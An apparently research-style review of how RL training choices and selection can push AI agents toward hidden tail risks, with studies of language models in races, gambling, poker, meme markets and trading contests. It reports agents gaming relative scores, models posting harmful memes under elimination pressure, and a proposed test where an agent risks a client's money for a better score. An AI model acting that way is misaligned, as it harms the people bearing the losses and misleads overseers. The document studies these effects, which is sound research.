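*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (Chen, Cheng and Hull, 2026) compared real and simulated training data for this kind of agent. When the agent was trained on historical prices and tested on 2018–2023, the average of its worst losses was 3.1% lower than with a standard hedging formula. It had learned a tilt in its hedging that disappeared when the researchers trained it on a textbook model of prices with constant volatility. The gain is small and comes from one historical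 period, but it is evidence that how an agent handles tail risk depends on the market it trained in.

Missing data can also make an agent too cautious. Tran and Yu describe Q-learners, simpler programs that keep a running estimate of each action's value. In a simulated trading market, these programs stopped placing aggressive orders that had looked bad by chance, so they never collected the data that would have corrected their low estimates. An early crash could likewise lead an agent to abandon a risky strategy. This bias works against long shots, which usually look bad at first, more than against strategies that usually look good.

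### Losses that are cut short

A floor on the reward works in training the way limited liability works for a bank's owners. A developer can introduce one without thinking about risk, for example by limiting rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable, or by ending an episode when the agent's budget runs out.

Ending the episode after a loss helps the agent less than it may seem, because the agent also misses the rewards from the remaining rounds. Suppose it keeps what it has earned so far and the loss itself counts as zero. The tail-risk strategy then earns an average of 5.4 a round, 0.4 more than the steady strategy. But if even one round remains, a 10% chance of missing at least 5 in later rewards lowers the expected total by at least 0.5, which outweighs the 0.4 gain. The agent therefore does best to play the steady strategy until the last round and then switch.

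The calculation changes when the loss is rarer. In the version that loses 4,000 once in 1,000 rounds, taking the risk gains the agent 0.994 a round, with only a 0.1% chance of forfeiting the rest of the episode. The agent should take the risk for about the last 180 rounds. In an episode of 100 rounds, it would do so from the start.

A loss can also be left out of the reward because it comes too late. Tran and Yu rewarded some of their pricing models only for the immediate profit from each price, and others for later profits as well, discounted by 10% a period. In one pair of runs against the undercutting rival, the models rewarded for later profits learned to match its cuts. When copies of them played each other, they earned nearly as much as a monopoly would. The models rewarded only for immediate profit settled close to the competitive price. The rival reacted to the models' prices in both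 cases, but its later reactions shaped their behaviour only when they counted towards the reward. Similarly, if a coding agent's training episode ends when its program passes the tests, a failure six months later can't influence what it learns.

### Losses that the group's spread shrinks

GRPO divides each attempt's distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation, which limits how low any attempt can score. Suppose nine attempts in a group of ten get the same reward and the tenth gets D less. The tenth is then 9D/10 below the average and the standard deviation is 3D/10, so it scores −3 whether D is 40 or 4 million.

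Now suppose a group contains five steady attempts and five tail-risk attempts, whose losses occur independently. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so if the tail-risk attempts' advantages have a positive total, training makes the tail-risk strategy more likely and the steady one less likely. The table shows the tail-risk total for each possible number of losses.

| Tail-risk attempts that lose 40 | Chance | Total advantage with division | Total advantage without division |
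|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | +5.0 | +2.5 |
| 1 | 32.8% | −1.5 | −20.5 |
| 2 | 7.3% | −2.4 | −43.5 |
| 3 | 0.8% | −3.2 | −66.5 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.05% | −4.0 or −5.0 | −89.5 or −112.5 |
| Average | | +2.3 | −9.0 |

When no attempt loses, steady attempts earn 5 and tail-risk attempts earn 6. The standard deviation is only 0.5, so each tail-risk attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each steady one gets −1. When one attempt loses, the standard deviation rises to 13.6. The losing attempt gets an advantage of −3, but the four lucky tail-risk attempts each get +0.37, slightly more than the steady attempts' +0.30. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore magnifies the small gains and shrinks the large loss, so on average training favours the worse strategy. Without this division, training favours the steady strategy, as the objection predicts. Making the loss a thousand times larger would only lower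 the tail-risk attempts' average total advantage from +2.3 to +2.2.

Larger groups weaken the effect because fewer of them avoid a loss. When attempts are split evenly between the two strategies, the tail-risk total is +1.9 in a group of 20 but −0.9 in a group of 40. If the loss were rarer, the group would have to be proportionally larger to weaken the effect as much.

Group size doesn't help if one event decides the result for every attempt. All five tail-risk attempts then gain together nine times in ten and lose together otherwise, which gives totals of +5 and −5 and an average of +4. Doubling the group just doubles the total. Researchers sometimes give all the attempts in a group the same random events on purpose, as Tran and Yu did, because it makes comparison fairer. (They subtracted the average but did not divide.)

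#### Overconfident forecasters

The clearest experimental evidence for this mechanism comes from training models to predict chance events. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) rewarded models with the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. An honest forecast earns the highest average reward under this rule. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecast of 99% scores 0.21 more than an honest one when the event happens and 3.0 less when it doesn't, so overconfidence resembles a tail-risk strategy in bringing frequent small gains and occasional large losses. But when a group is split evenly between the two forecasts, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the gains and losses the same size, with the better forecast scoring +1 and the other −1. The overconfident forecast gets the +1 four times in five, so it has the higher average score.

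Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on a toy model answering questions from 20 categories, each with its own probability of a yes. Trained with standard GRPO, the model gave 99% to anything more likely than not and 1% to everything else. Its forecasts were off by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points without GRPO's division step. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments. The errors were 29 points with the division and 4 without. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions was almost the same either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

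Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *AlphaBet*, a much larger agent that searches the news and forecasts events from a prediction market. They show that in large groups, division pushes forecasts toward the wrong probabilities, because it in effect divides each outcome's true probability by how widely the attempts' scores vary when that outcome occurs. If the true chances are 80% and 20%, and scores vary three times as much on the unlikely outcome, training pushes the forecasts toward 92% and 8%. In their runs the distortion made forecasts too extreme, though in principle it could also make them too moderate. Dividing steadily worsened the agent's probability scores during training and left its accuracy about the same.

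In both studies, the training data included the losses, and the agents learned to risk them anyway. This answers the objection for one widely used training method. However, the agents were making forecasts, and they competed only against their own other attempts.

#### Scores based on rank

Ranking the attempts discards the size of a loss before any division by the standard deviation. Under the even spacing that Zhang and colleagues use in ArenaRL, the five tail-risk attempts in the group of ten would have an average total of +3.5, compared with +2.3 under ordinary GRPO. Leaving out the division wouldn't help, because the ranks in a group of ten always have the same spread. A larger group wouldn't help either, because a tail-risk attempt would still beat a steady one nine times in ten. *RRC* (2026) has the same effect because it bases each attempt's reward on how many others it beats.

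These methods are safer than the numbers indicate when the judge evaluates more than results. ArenaRL's judge also evaluates each attempt's reasoning and tool use, so it could mark down an attempt that skipped a check even if nothing went wrong. The numbers apply fully only when attempts are ranked by realised outcomes, such as profits.

When an attempt's reward depends on the rest of its group, GRPO can also reward it for making the others do worse. Gao and colleagues prove that in a group of K such attempts, GRPO trains each one on its own reward minus 1/(K − 1) times whatever it adds to the others' rewards. They tested this by training a model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion surveys, with a penalty for repeating another attempt's answer. With groups of two, GRPO drove the model to the most common answer and raised its error from 0.20 to 0.49, while a corrected method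 lowered it to 0.08. If several attempts traded in one simulated market, GRPO would reward an attempt for pushing the others into losses, which could teach an agent to cause crashes as well as to risk them.

### What happens when developers drop the division

Some developers have already dropped the division for unrelated reasons. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) recounts that a 2025 variant called Dr. GRPO removed it, along with an adjustment for answer length, because the division weighted questions differently depending on their difficulty. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when rewards were graded and noisy, since dividing by a small spread magnifies noise. Dropping it made little difference on mathematics problems marked right or wrong. In *Prompt Dominance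 and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model scored 52.9% and 54.4% on school mathematics without either adjustment and 52.6% with both, a gap no larger than the usual variation between runs.

Removing the division can make a model perform worse. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the correct format. With the division, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the correct format 76% of the time. Without it, the model never did, and its accuracy was about a percentage point lower. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division is useful because it adjusts the size of each training step to the problem.

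None of these comparisons measured tail risk. Most used tasks in which the lowest possible score was zero, for a wrong answer, so there was no large loss for the division to shrink. Their mixed results are therefore weak evidence about agents that handle money or equipment, where the case for dropping the division is stronger. Dropping it also doesn't help with losses that are missing from the data, cut off by a floor or hidden by a ranking.

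### Training for the best of several attempts

Some training rewards an agent only for its best attempt out of k. This makes sense for problems whose answers are easy to check, because a user can run the model eight times and keep the answer that works. But it also rewards variation. If an agent's scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight attempts is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the agent's average. An agent with an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 therefore has an expected best score of 1.4, while an agent with a lower average of −0.5 but a standard deviation of 2 has an expected best score of 2.3.

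The strategies in the running example show which kind of risk benefits:

| Strategy | Average of one attempt | Expected best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 | 5 |
| Tail-risk | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Lottery ticket | 1.4 | 23.0 |

The tail-risk strategy overtakes the steady one because a loss counts only if all eight attempts fail. But the lottery ticket does far better, so this objective mainly encourages long shots, as a single prize does when there are many contestants.

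*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives an example closer to tail risk. An agent aims at a point on a line and misses by a random amount. The reward grows as the landing point approaches 1 and drops to zero beyond it. The more attempts (k) the agent gets, the closer to 1 it should aim, because one attempt that lands just short of 1 is enough.

They also trained two language models on mathematics problems. Training Gemma 2 for the best of eight attempts instead of single attempts raised its chance of at least one correct answer in eight from 37.1% to 42.6%, but lowered its chance of answering correctly at the first attempt from 22.2% to 20.7%. Llama 3.1's first-attempt score also fell, from 51.2% to 48.6%. Changing k, the number of attempts, during training can improve both scores. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025)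 uses another method, which deliberately makes training risk-seeking, but only moderately, to limit the harm to first attempts.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes the fall in first-attempt scores to conflicts between what different prompts teach the model, so the fall doesn't prove that the models had learned to take more risks. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem also harms nobody if the user discards it. The danger arises when an operator trains an agent to maximize the best of eight attempts and then lets it act only once, or lets it make all eight attempts in the real world, where the operator can't discard the seven worst.

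### Selection among finished agents

When an attempt in training ends in a loss, the strategy behind it is penalized, which affects every later attempt, whereas selection penalizes only the agent that suffered the loss. The records of agents that took the same risk and were lucky are unaffected.

Suppose an operator tests 200 trading agents for two years. Half are steady, and the other half earn slightly more each month but have a 1% monthly chance of a crash. After 24 months, about 79 of the risky agents (100 × 0.99^24) will not have crashed, and they will fill the top 79 places. If the operator keeps the best 50, all of them will carry the hidden risk, and about 11 would be expected to crash in the following two years. If some of the risky agents had taken twice the exposure for twice the extra income, those that avoided a crash would rank highest. Selection can thus favour larger risks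 as well as make risk-taking more common.

AI developers already choose among many versions of a model. Singh and colleagues argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that publishing only the best of several private scores breaks Chatbot Arena's assumption that each rating is an unbiased sample of a model's quality. In their simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one when only the weaker family's developer can test in private. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the rating gain from this selection, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

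Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, and each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points above its true rating by luck alone. Real versions differ, which gives a developer a wider range of scores to choose from. Two versions of a larger model that they tested scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

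This is good evidence that developers select on noisy scores, but it isn't evidence that they select for tail risk. Visitors vote on answers to their own questions, and a version that takes more risk has no obvious advantage with them. The leaderboard does show how easily selection can miss a rare fault. A model that fails disastrously in one conversation in 10,000 has a 74% chance of showing no such failure in 3,000 votes, and it would lose one vote for each failure that did occur.

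*Decomposing Financial Market Dynamics via Mechanism Analysis in an Evolutionary Multi-Agent Simulation* (Chen, 2026) comes closer to testing selection for risk. The simulation has 120 trading agents, each with 16 inherited traits such as overconfidence and a leverage limit. In the basic version, the fifth of agents with the best returns relative to their volatility became the parents of the next generation. After 50 generations, the population scored about 55 out of 100 on a fragility index, compared with about 25 when the selection rule also favoured low leverage.

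The comparison suggests, as we would expect from Lo's fund, that adjusting returns for volatility doesn't remove fragile traits. But leverage is part of the index, so a rule that favours low leverage would lower the index almost automatically. The simulator also capped agents' leverage in trades, and Chen notes that the index describes the agents' traits and doesn't measure tail risk.

### Learned, lucky or deliberate

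An agent that takes a tail risk may have learned to do so in training, survived a selection process by luck, or worked out that the contest rewards it. Its trades could be the same in each case, so other evidence is needed to identify the cause. If the agent learned the strategy, earlier versions from the same training run should use it less. If the agent was selected, it will have behaved the same way all along, and the agents that the operator dropped will include others that took the same risk and failed. If the agent understands the contest, its behaviour should change when someone changes the rules in its instructions, without any further training. Experiments on prompted models test this last possibility.

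Tran and Yu's method could help tell these cases apart. They copied a simulated market mid-run, changed one agent's action in the copy, kept the random events the same, and compared what the other agent did next. A researcher could copy a contest and change only the standings. An agent following a fixed habit would act the same, while one playing for rank might take more risk when behind. In Tran and Yu's tests, models that trained against copies of themselves learned fixed rules and hardly reacted to their rivals. Most of the untrained models that wrote about starting a price war never started one, so an agent's stated reasoning is weak evidence of why it acts.

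No published experiment appears to have shown directly that an AI agent trained on relative performance learns to hide a tail risk. The overconfident forecasters are the nearest case. They learned to accept rare large losses for frequent small gains because of a relative score, but the losses were visible in the training record and easy to measure.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by training copies of one model in a simulated market where selling crash insurance loses money on average, using GRPO with the division for some copies and without it for others. They would vary the group size and the frequency of crashes, and measure how much insurance each copy sells. If the arithmetic above holds in this market, the copies trained with the division should sell more than the others when groups are small, and at any group size when a single crash hits every attempt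 at once.

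## Experiments on language models in contests and gambling games

A language model that reads the rules of a contest might take a tail risk on purpose, even without further training. Five recent studies are relevant, including one with human players. Their games are less realistic than trading contests with real money, but researchers can repeat the same situation hundreds of times and change one condition at a time.

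### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a game in which two companies race to develop a technology. Each round, both players simultaneously choose either safe development, which moves their company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also pays more within the round. Two safe players get 1 each and two unsafe players get 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one gets 2.4 and the safe one gets 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end wins a prize of 100, which is shared if there is a tie.

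The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser faces no setback, however often it played unsafe.

Because the prize depends on rank, a tiny lead is worth a great deal. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe tie and earn 59 each. If one of them plays unsafe just once, it wins by half a step, and its expected earnings rise to 103 if the maximum risk is 60% and to 99 if it is 90%. If both always play unsafe, they tie again, and each can expect only 27 when the maximum risk is 60%. When the maximum is 10%, each can expect 61, slightly more than if both always played safe.

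The experiment was completed online by 340 people. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a comparison between the 60% and 90% versions, expecting less unsafe play at 90%. Players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both. The researchers later added the 10% version, in which players chose it 64% of the time. That difference was barely significant in a simple comparison and not significant after accounting for players' sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk.

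The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step of lead went with about 26% lower odds of playing unsafe, so players who were behind took more risk than players who were ahead. This result is fragile, with a p-value of 0.048 in one full version of the analysis and 0.113 in another that left out the player's first move. After a round in which the player had chosen unsafe development, the estimate was reversed, with a larger lead going with higher odds of playing unsafe. As with trailing fund managers, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that those who are behind take more risk.

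The rival's last move was a clearer predictor of unsafe play. The odds that a player would play unsafe were about 80% higher after a round in which only its rival had done so than after a round in which both had played safe. Some of what looks like fear of falling behind may therefore be retaliation, since a player usually falls behind because its rival has played unsafe.

### The same race with language models

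In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

The models also reacted differently to the size of the risk. Gemini 3 Flash always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, and 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at 10% and almost never at 90%, which makes sense given the payoffs above. GPT-5-nano seldom played unsafe at any level.

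Pham and colleagues tested how rank affected play in races with three to five companies, using only the two GPT models. In some races, the prompt also described the company's executive as risk-seeking. The table shows how often companies in each position played unsafe.

| | In the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
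| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano appears to take more risk when it is behind, but this pattern reverses when the prompt describes a risk-seeking executive. Pham and colleagues suggest this is because unsafe moves carry a company forward, so the companies that make them most often tend to end up in the lead.

The pattern in the first row is also open to doubt. The researchers counted companies tied for first as leaders, so if every company in a race plays safe, all of them are leaders. A company can be last only if another has played unsafe. The low figure for leaders may therefore come partly from races in which no company had started taking risks. Researchers would have to assign positions at random to test whether position itself affects risk-taking.

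The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than rank. Replacing the most cautious description of the executive with the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points across the models in that test.

A risky choice is also hard to interpret if the model has misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues audited one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with questions about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and got expected payoffs right 17% of the time. The audit shows only that a model can recite the rules without being able to use them. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model and was not one of the seven, so those models may understand the game much better.

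### Bets without rivals

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) studied risk-taking without rivals. Six models, all older and weaker than today's best, played a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% on average. A game started with $100 and ended when the model stopped or ran out of money. The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3% of games when every bet was fixed at $10, and in 5% to 72% when they could bet anything from $5 to $100.

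Larger bets explain only part of the difference. Three of the models also played with a cap on bets, and either had to bet the full cap every time or could choose a smaller amount. On average they went bankrupt more often when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the cap. With another model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, the researchers added one freedom at a time:

| Who sets the stake | Average stake | Average rounds played | Bankrupt |
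|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 | $67.80 | 1.0 | 2% |
| The model, once, up to $70 | $36.60 | 1.9 | 5% |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | $30.90 | 15.9 | 85% |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | $31.10 | 15.1 | 80% |

LLaMA went bankrupt most often when its bets were smallest, because it kept playing. When the stake was fixed at $70, it often declined to bet and usually stopped after a loss. When it could choose a new stake each round, it always bet again after its first loss. This shows persistence in a losing game where most rounds end in a loss, so it is weak evidence about whether a model would accept a rare large loss in return for steady gains.

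Telling models to set their own goals also made them go bankrupt more often. In an investment game, the models could leave with their money or choose among three gambles that lost money on average. With this instruction, 36% of games ended in bankruptcy, compared with 19% without it. Telling them to maximise their reward made no difference by itself. The effect of self-set goals came mainly from four commercial models. In the two open models, bankruptcy rose by about 2 percentage points, which could be chance.

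Models with a target also chose the most variable gamble more often. In the open models' version, this gamble paid nine times the stake one time in ten, a long shot like the lottery ticket in the running example. A target can make such a gamble attractive. Suppose a model with $100 aims for $500 and stakes $50. Winning the long shot takes it to exactly $500, while winning the least variable gamble, which pays 1.8 times the stake, takes it only to $140. A target far above the current balance puts an agent in much the same position as a failing bank, even though nobody will close the agent down. Some models raised their target as they played, so reaching it didn't end the gambling.

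Among prompts with the same number of added instructions, those that gave both the win rate and the payout led to bankruptcy rates about 5 to 8 percentage points lower than the others. For some models, explaining that the slot machine lost money on average and that stopping immediately was best had a larger effect. With this explanation, LLaMA's bankruptcy rate with free bets fell from 82% to 47%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 32% to 2%. At least some of the gambling therefore came from a failure to work out the odds or act on them, rather than from a strategic response to a reward.

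### Winning hands at poker

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet all their chips on any turn. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 was the most aggressive. It voluntarily entered about 45% of hands, compared with about 18% for the most cautious models. Each model won about 17% of hands, because six identical players at a table must each win about a sixth on average.

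At mixed tables, GPT-5.4 became even more aggressive and won 31% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro became more cautious and won 8%. An aggressive player can collect many small pots when cautious rivals fold. But the win rate counts hands, not chips, and the reported winnings cover only the hands a model won, so a player could have the highest win rate and still lose money overall.

The researchers also changed a model's position by cutting its stack from 1,000 chips to 500 or 100 without changing its rivals' stacks. Most models entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 kept entering hands but made fewer opening raises with 100 chips, and Gemini's play hardly changed. None of this looks like gambling for resurrection, but the researchers asked only for a legal move and offered no prize for finishing ahead, so a model with few chips had no stated reason to catch up.

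### Harmful posts under threat of elimination

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that contests favour risky strategies. Ten models acted as investors in a simulated social media market. In each round they chose a meme and a community to post it in, and earned "karma" based on the meme's popularity. For most of the events the memes were about, harmful memes could earn the most karma if posted to a receptive community. But they also had a 30% chance of being removed and were the worse choice on average. The prompt warned that harmful memes might be removed.

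In a tournament where the models could see each other's karma, the strategy of choosing harmful memes did badly. Qwen3-235B chose them 22% of the time and won with 74,309 karma. Gemma 3 27B chose them 92% of the time and came last with 32,465. Gemma's results were also less steady, with an average gain per round of 0.3 times the standard deviation, compared with 2.3 times for Qwen. Sakib and colleagues estimate that nine of the ten models would have earned more by replacing their harmful choices with good-quality humorous ones.

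The ranking alone doesn't prove that harmful memes caused the poor results, because the models differ in more than their willingness to post them. Mistral Large chose harmful memes half the time and still finished fourth. The estimates for individual models are better evidence because each compares a model's harmful posts with its own humorous ones.

We can't learn much about hidden tail risk from these results, because removals were common and counted immediately. An agent that posts ten harmful memes has only a 3% chance of avoiding removal, so the penalty soon appears in its score.

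In single-agent runs, Sakib and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with pressure prompts. In the latter, they told the model that it had to reach a high karma target or be eliminated, and that it was to blame for a run of poor results. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by 15 percentage points on average.

The researchers then added these elements one at a time for three models. The higher target alone raised the rate of harmful choices 9 percentage points above the ordinary level. Adding the elimination rule brought the increase to 29 points, but adding a losing history as well reduced it to 14. The elimination rule therefore mattered more than telling the model it was losing. The effect varied widely, and for GPT-5.1 the losing history eliminated the increase.

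In the tournament, models whose actual standing was above the median chose harmful memes about as often as those below it. Models chose harmful memes 63% of the time after having a post removed, compared with 35% after a round without a removal. Sakib and colleagues conclude that punishment didn't deter them. But models that often post harmful memes also have more posts removed, so these rates would differ even if no model reacted to a removal.

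### An experiment that would test the question directly

In all five studies, the models could see that they might lose, and losses reduced their money, chips or karma. None of the studies tested a tail risk that was missing from the record used to judge the agent. The table shows that they also rarely varied the reward scheme or the agent's position.

| Study | Reward scheme | Agent's position | Risk |
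|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Not varied | Not varied; it arose during play | Visible, odds given |
| Pham and colleagues | Round payoffs changed with the number of players | Not varied; it arose during play | Visible, odds given |
| Lee and colleagues | Not varied, but some prompts asked for a target | Not varied; no rivals | Visible, odds sometimes left out |
| Rong and colleagues | Not varied | Varied by cutting one model's chips | Visible stakes, rivals' cards unknown |
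| Sakib and colleagues | Varied by adding an elimination rule | Varied only by describing a losing history | Visible, with a warning |

A direct test could offer an agent the steady strategy, the tail-risk strategy and the lottery ticket from the running example. The agent would play one round against a program that always plays steady, so it couldn't be reacting to a rival's aggression. Researchers would randomly start the agent 5 ahead, level or 5 behind. They would score some agents on their earnings in the round and others only on whether they finished ahead, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows an agent's expected share of a win.

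| Starting position | Steady | Tail-risk | Lottery ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ahead | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Level | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 5 behind | 0% | 0% | 10% |

An agent that plays for rank should choose the steady strategy when ahead, the tail-risk strategy when tied and the lottery ticket when behind. An agent that plays for average earnings should always choose the steady strategy. Neither a general taste for risk nor a general dislike of it would produce the same switch between strategies.

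To test hidden risk, the researchers would settle the score in half the runs before any loss of 40 arrived, and a client would bear the loss afterwards. In those runs, the tail-risk strategy would always score 6. The prompt would explain this, so an agent that chose the strategy would knowingly risk the client's money for a better score. Another version would leave the odds out of the prompt but let the agent look up a long history of results that included some losses. This would show whether agents judged on a short record check a longer one.

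Two scoring rules, three positions and two times for settling the score would give 12 combinations. About 300 independent runs of each would usually be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30% in how often agents choose the tail-risk strategy. The researchers should record choices instead of earnings, which depend on luck. They should also check beforehand that each model can calculate the payoffs, and give the strategies neutral names. They should vary the wording too, because a short description of an executive changed play so much in the race.

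The same test could show how training affects risk-taking. Researchers would train one copy of a model on its earnings and another on its rank, then give both copies the same prompts. If the copy trained on rank chose the tail-risk strategy more often even when the prompt scored it on its full earnings, it would have learned a habit that persists without a contest. If the two copies chose alike under every scoring rule, any tail risks they took would more likely be a response to the rules than a result of the difference in training.

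## What language-model trading agents have done in markets

Alpha Arena exposes language models to fees, leverage and sudden price moves, which laboratory games leave out. For its first season, in October and November 2025, the organiser Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency for 17 days. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price, never expire and allow leveraged bets on a rise or fall. 新浪网 reports a maximum leverage of 20 times, and its figures for the losing models differ from the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

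| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Return, ForkLog | Return, 新浪网 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% | −30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% | −56.7% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −57.9% | −45.3% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% | −62.7% |

ForkLog's balances came from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, so they are probably more reliable. Based on them, the six models together lost about 30% of their money. The standings also changed quickly. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* showed DeepSeek leading with a 46% gain during the season, but DeepSeek had lost most of that gain by the end.

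In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the organiser, Nof1, reports that the models' only goal was to maximise profit. Every two or three minutes, each model received market data and the state of its own account, including its Sharpe ratio, which Nof1 supplied to counter risky behaviour. The prompt extracts that Nof1 published don't mention rivals, so the first season's losses are unlikely to have come from models trying to beat each other.

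Nof1, the organiser, had more influence on risk than the ranking did. In trial runs, the models traded so often for tiny gains that fees dominated their results. Nof1 responded by encouraging fewer and larger positions, introducing leverage, and tying the size of each position to the model's stated confidence. Nof1 also liked leverage because it produces results sooner. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's. Confidence appeared unrelated to trading performance, so the sizing rule could lead a model to bet more just because it habitually reported high confidence.

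In one trade, Claude had about $10,260 in its account and used the maximum leverage of 20 to buy $67,000 worth of bitcoin. A price fall of less than 4% would have led to liquidation. Claude also set an automatic sale at 1.5% below the purchase price, which would have cost it about $1,000, and another at 2.8% above it. The price rose, and Claude made about $1,840. This trade doesn't fit the pattern of the tail-risk strategy, because the planned gain was larger than the planned loss. It would have fit only if the price had fallen too fast for the automatic sale to work, in which case Claude could have lost the roughly $3,300 backing the position.

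### A season with one visible ranking

In the next season, eight models traded under four conditions for two weeks from 20 November 2025. They traded contracts tied to US technology shares and the Nasdaq 100 index. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* quotes Nof1's announcement that it had put in $320,000 in total.

| Condition | What set it apart |
|---|---|
| New Baseline | No special restrictions |
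| Monk Mode | Stricter risk management and less frequent trading |
| Situational Awareness | Rivals' balances and ranks shown, with the aim of coming first |
| Max Leverage | High leverage |

According to Lu, the last condition forced leverage of 20x on index trades and 10x on others, but 新浪网 reported that it lifted the leverage limit.

The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, and only six made a profit, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 had the best result, gaining 34.59% in the rank-aware condition. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt.

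Grok's gain doesn't show that seeing the ranking made it bolder and that boldness paid off, because the best of 32 accounts could have done this well by luck alone. The six returns in the first season had a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. If the 32 later returns had the same spread around an average loss of a third, and only luck separated them, we would expect the best account to gain about 38%. Grok gained no more than that. The estimate is rough because it treats the accounts as independent and their returns as following a bell curve. Even if the conditions made no difference, the best account had a one in four chance of being in the rank-aware condition.

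Other contests show the same contrast between the winner and the typical entrant. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle followed 11 market contests between AI models. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two.

Comparing averages across conditions would be fairer than looking at the winner, but eight models are too few. With a standard deviation of 34 points, two groups of eight would have to differ by roughly 35 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. All the accounts also traded during the same two weeks, so a strategy that suited those weeks might have failed in others.

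The rank-aware condition also seems to have changed two things at once, by showing the standings and by making first place the aim, so even a clear effect couldn't be traced to one of them. Returns are also a poor measure of risk-taking, because a model can gain 35% with modest leverage in a good fortnight. The number of trades is little better, since a model that trades rarely may still make large trades. Grok also did well in the other three conditions. Sina (新浪网) gives its return over all four as 12.11%, which implies an average of about 4.6% in those three. According to the article, the test can't show whether Grok traded so little because it saw its rivals' ranks or because of market conditions.

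Lu followed DeepSeek's accounts in the baseline and Monk Mode conditions until 12 December, after the contest had officially ended. By then, the baseline account had lost about half its money and the Monk Mode account had gained 7%, although average leverage was 9.4 in both. The different instructions may have caused some of this gap, but one account per condition is too few to tell how much.

### Leverage set by a slider

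*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* provides much more evidence, from two fleets of agents. In the first, 3,505 customers funded agents that traded newly created cryptocurrency tokens with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The median account lost about half its starting value. In the second, which ran from June to August, customers created more than 500 agents to trade perpetual futures, mostly with simulated money at live prices.

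Customers configured each agent with written instructions and five sliders, including one for risk tolerance. In the second fleet, each one-step increase in the risk tolerance setting raised leverage by about 0.4. When customers specified leverage in their instructions, the agents followed it closely. Market conditions and the agents' own recent profits had no comparable effect on the size of their bets.

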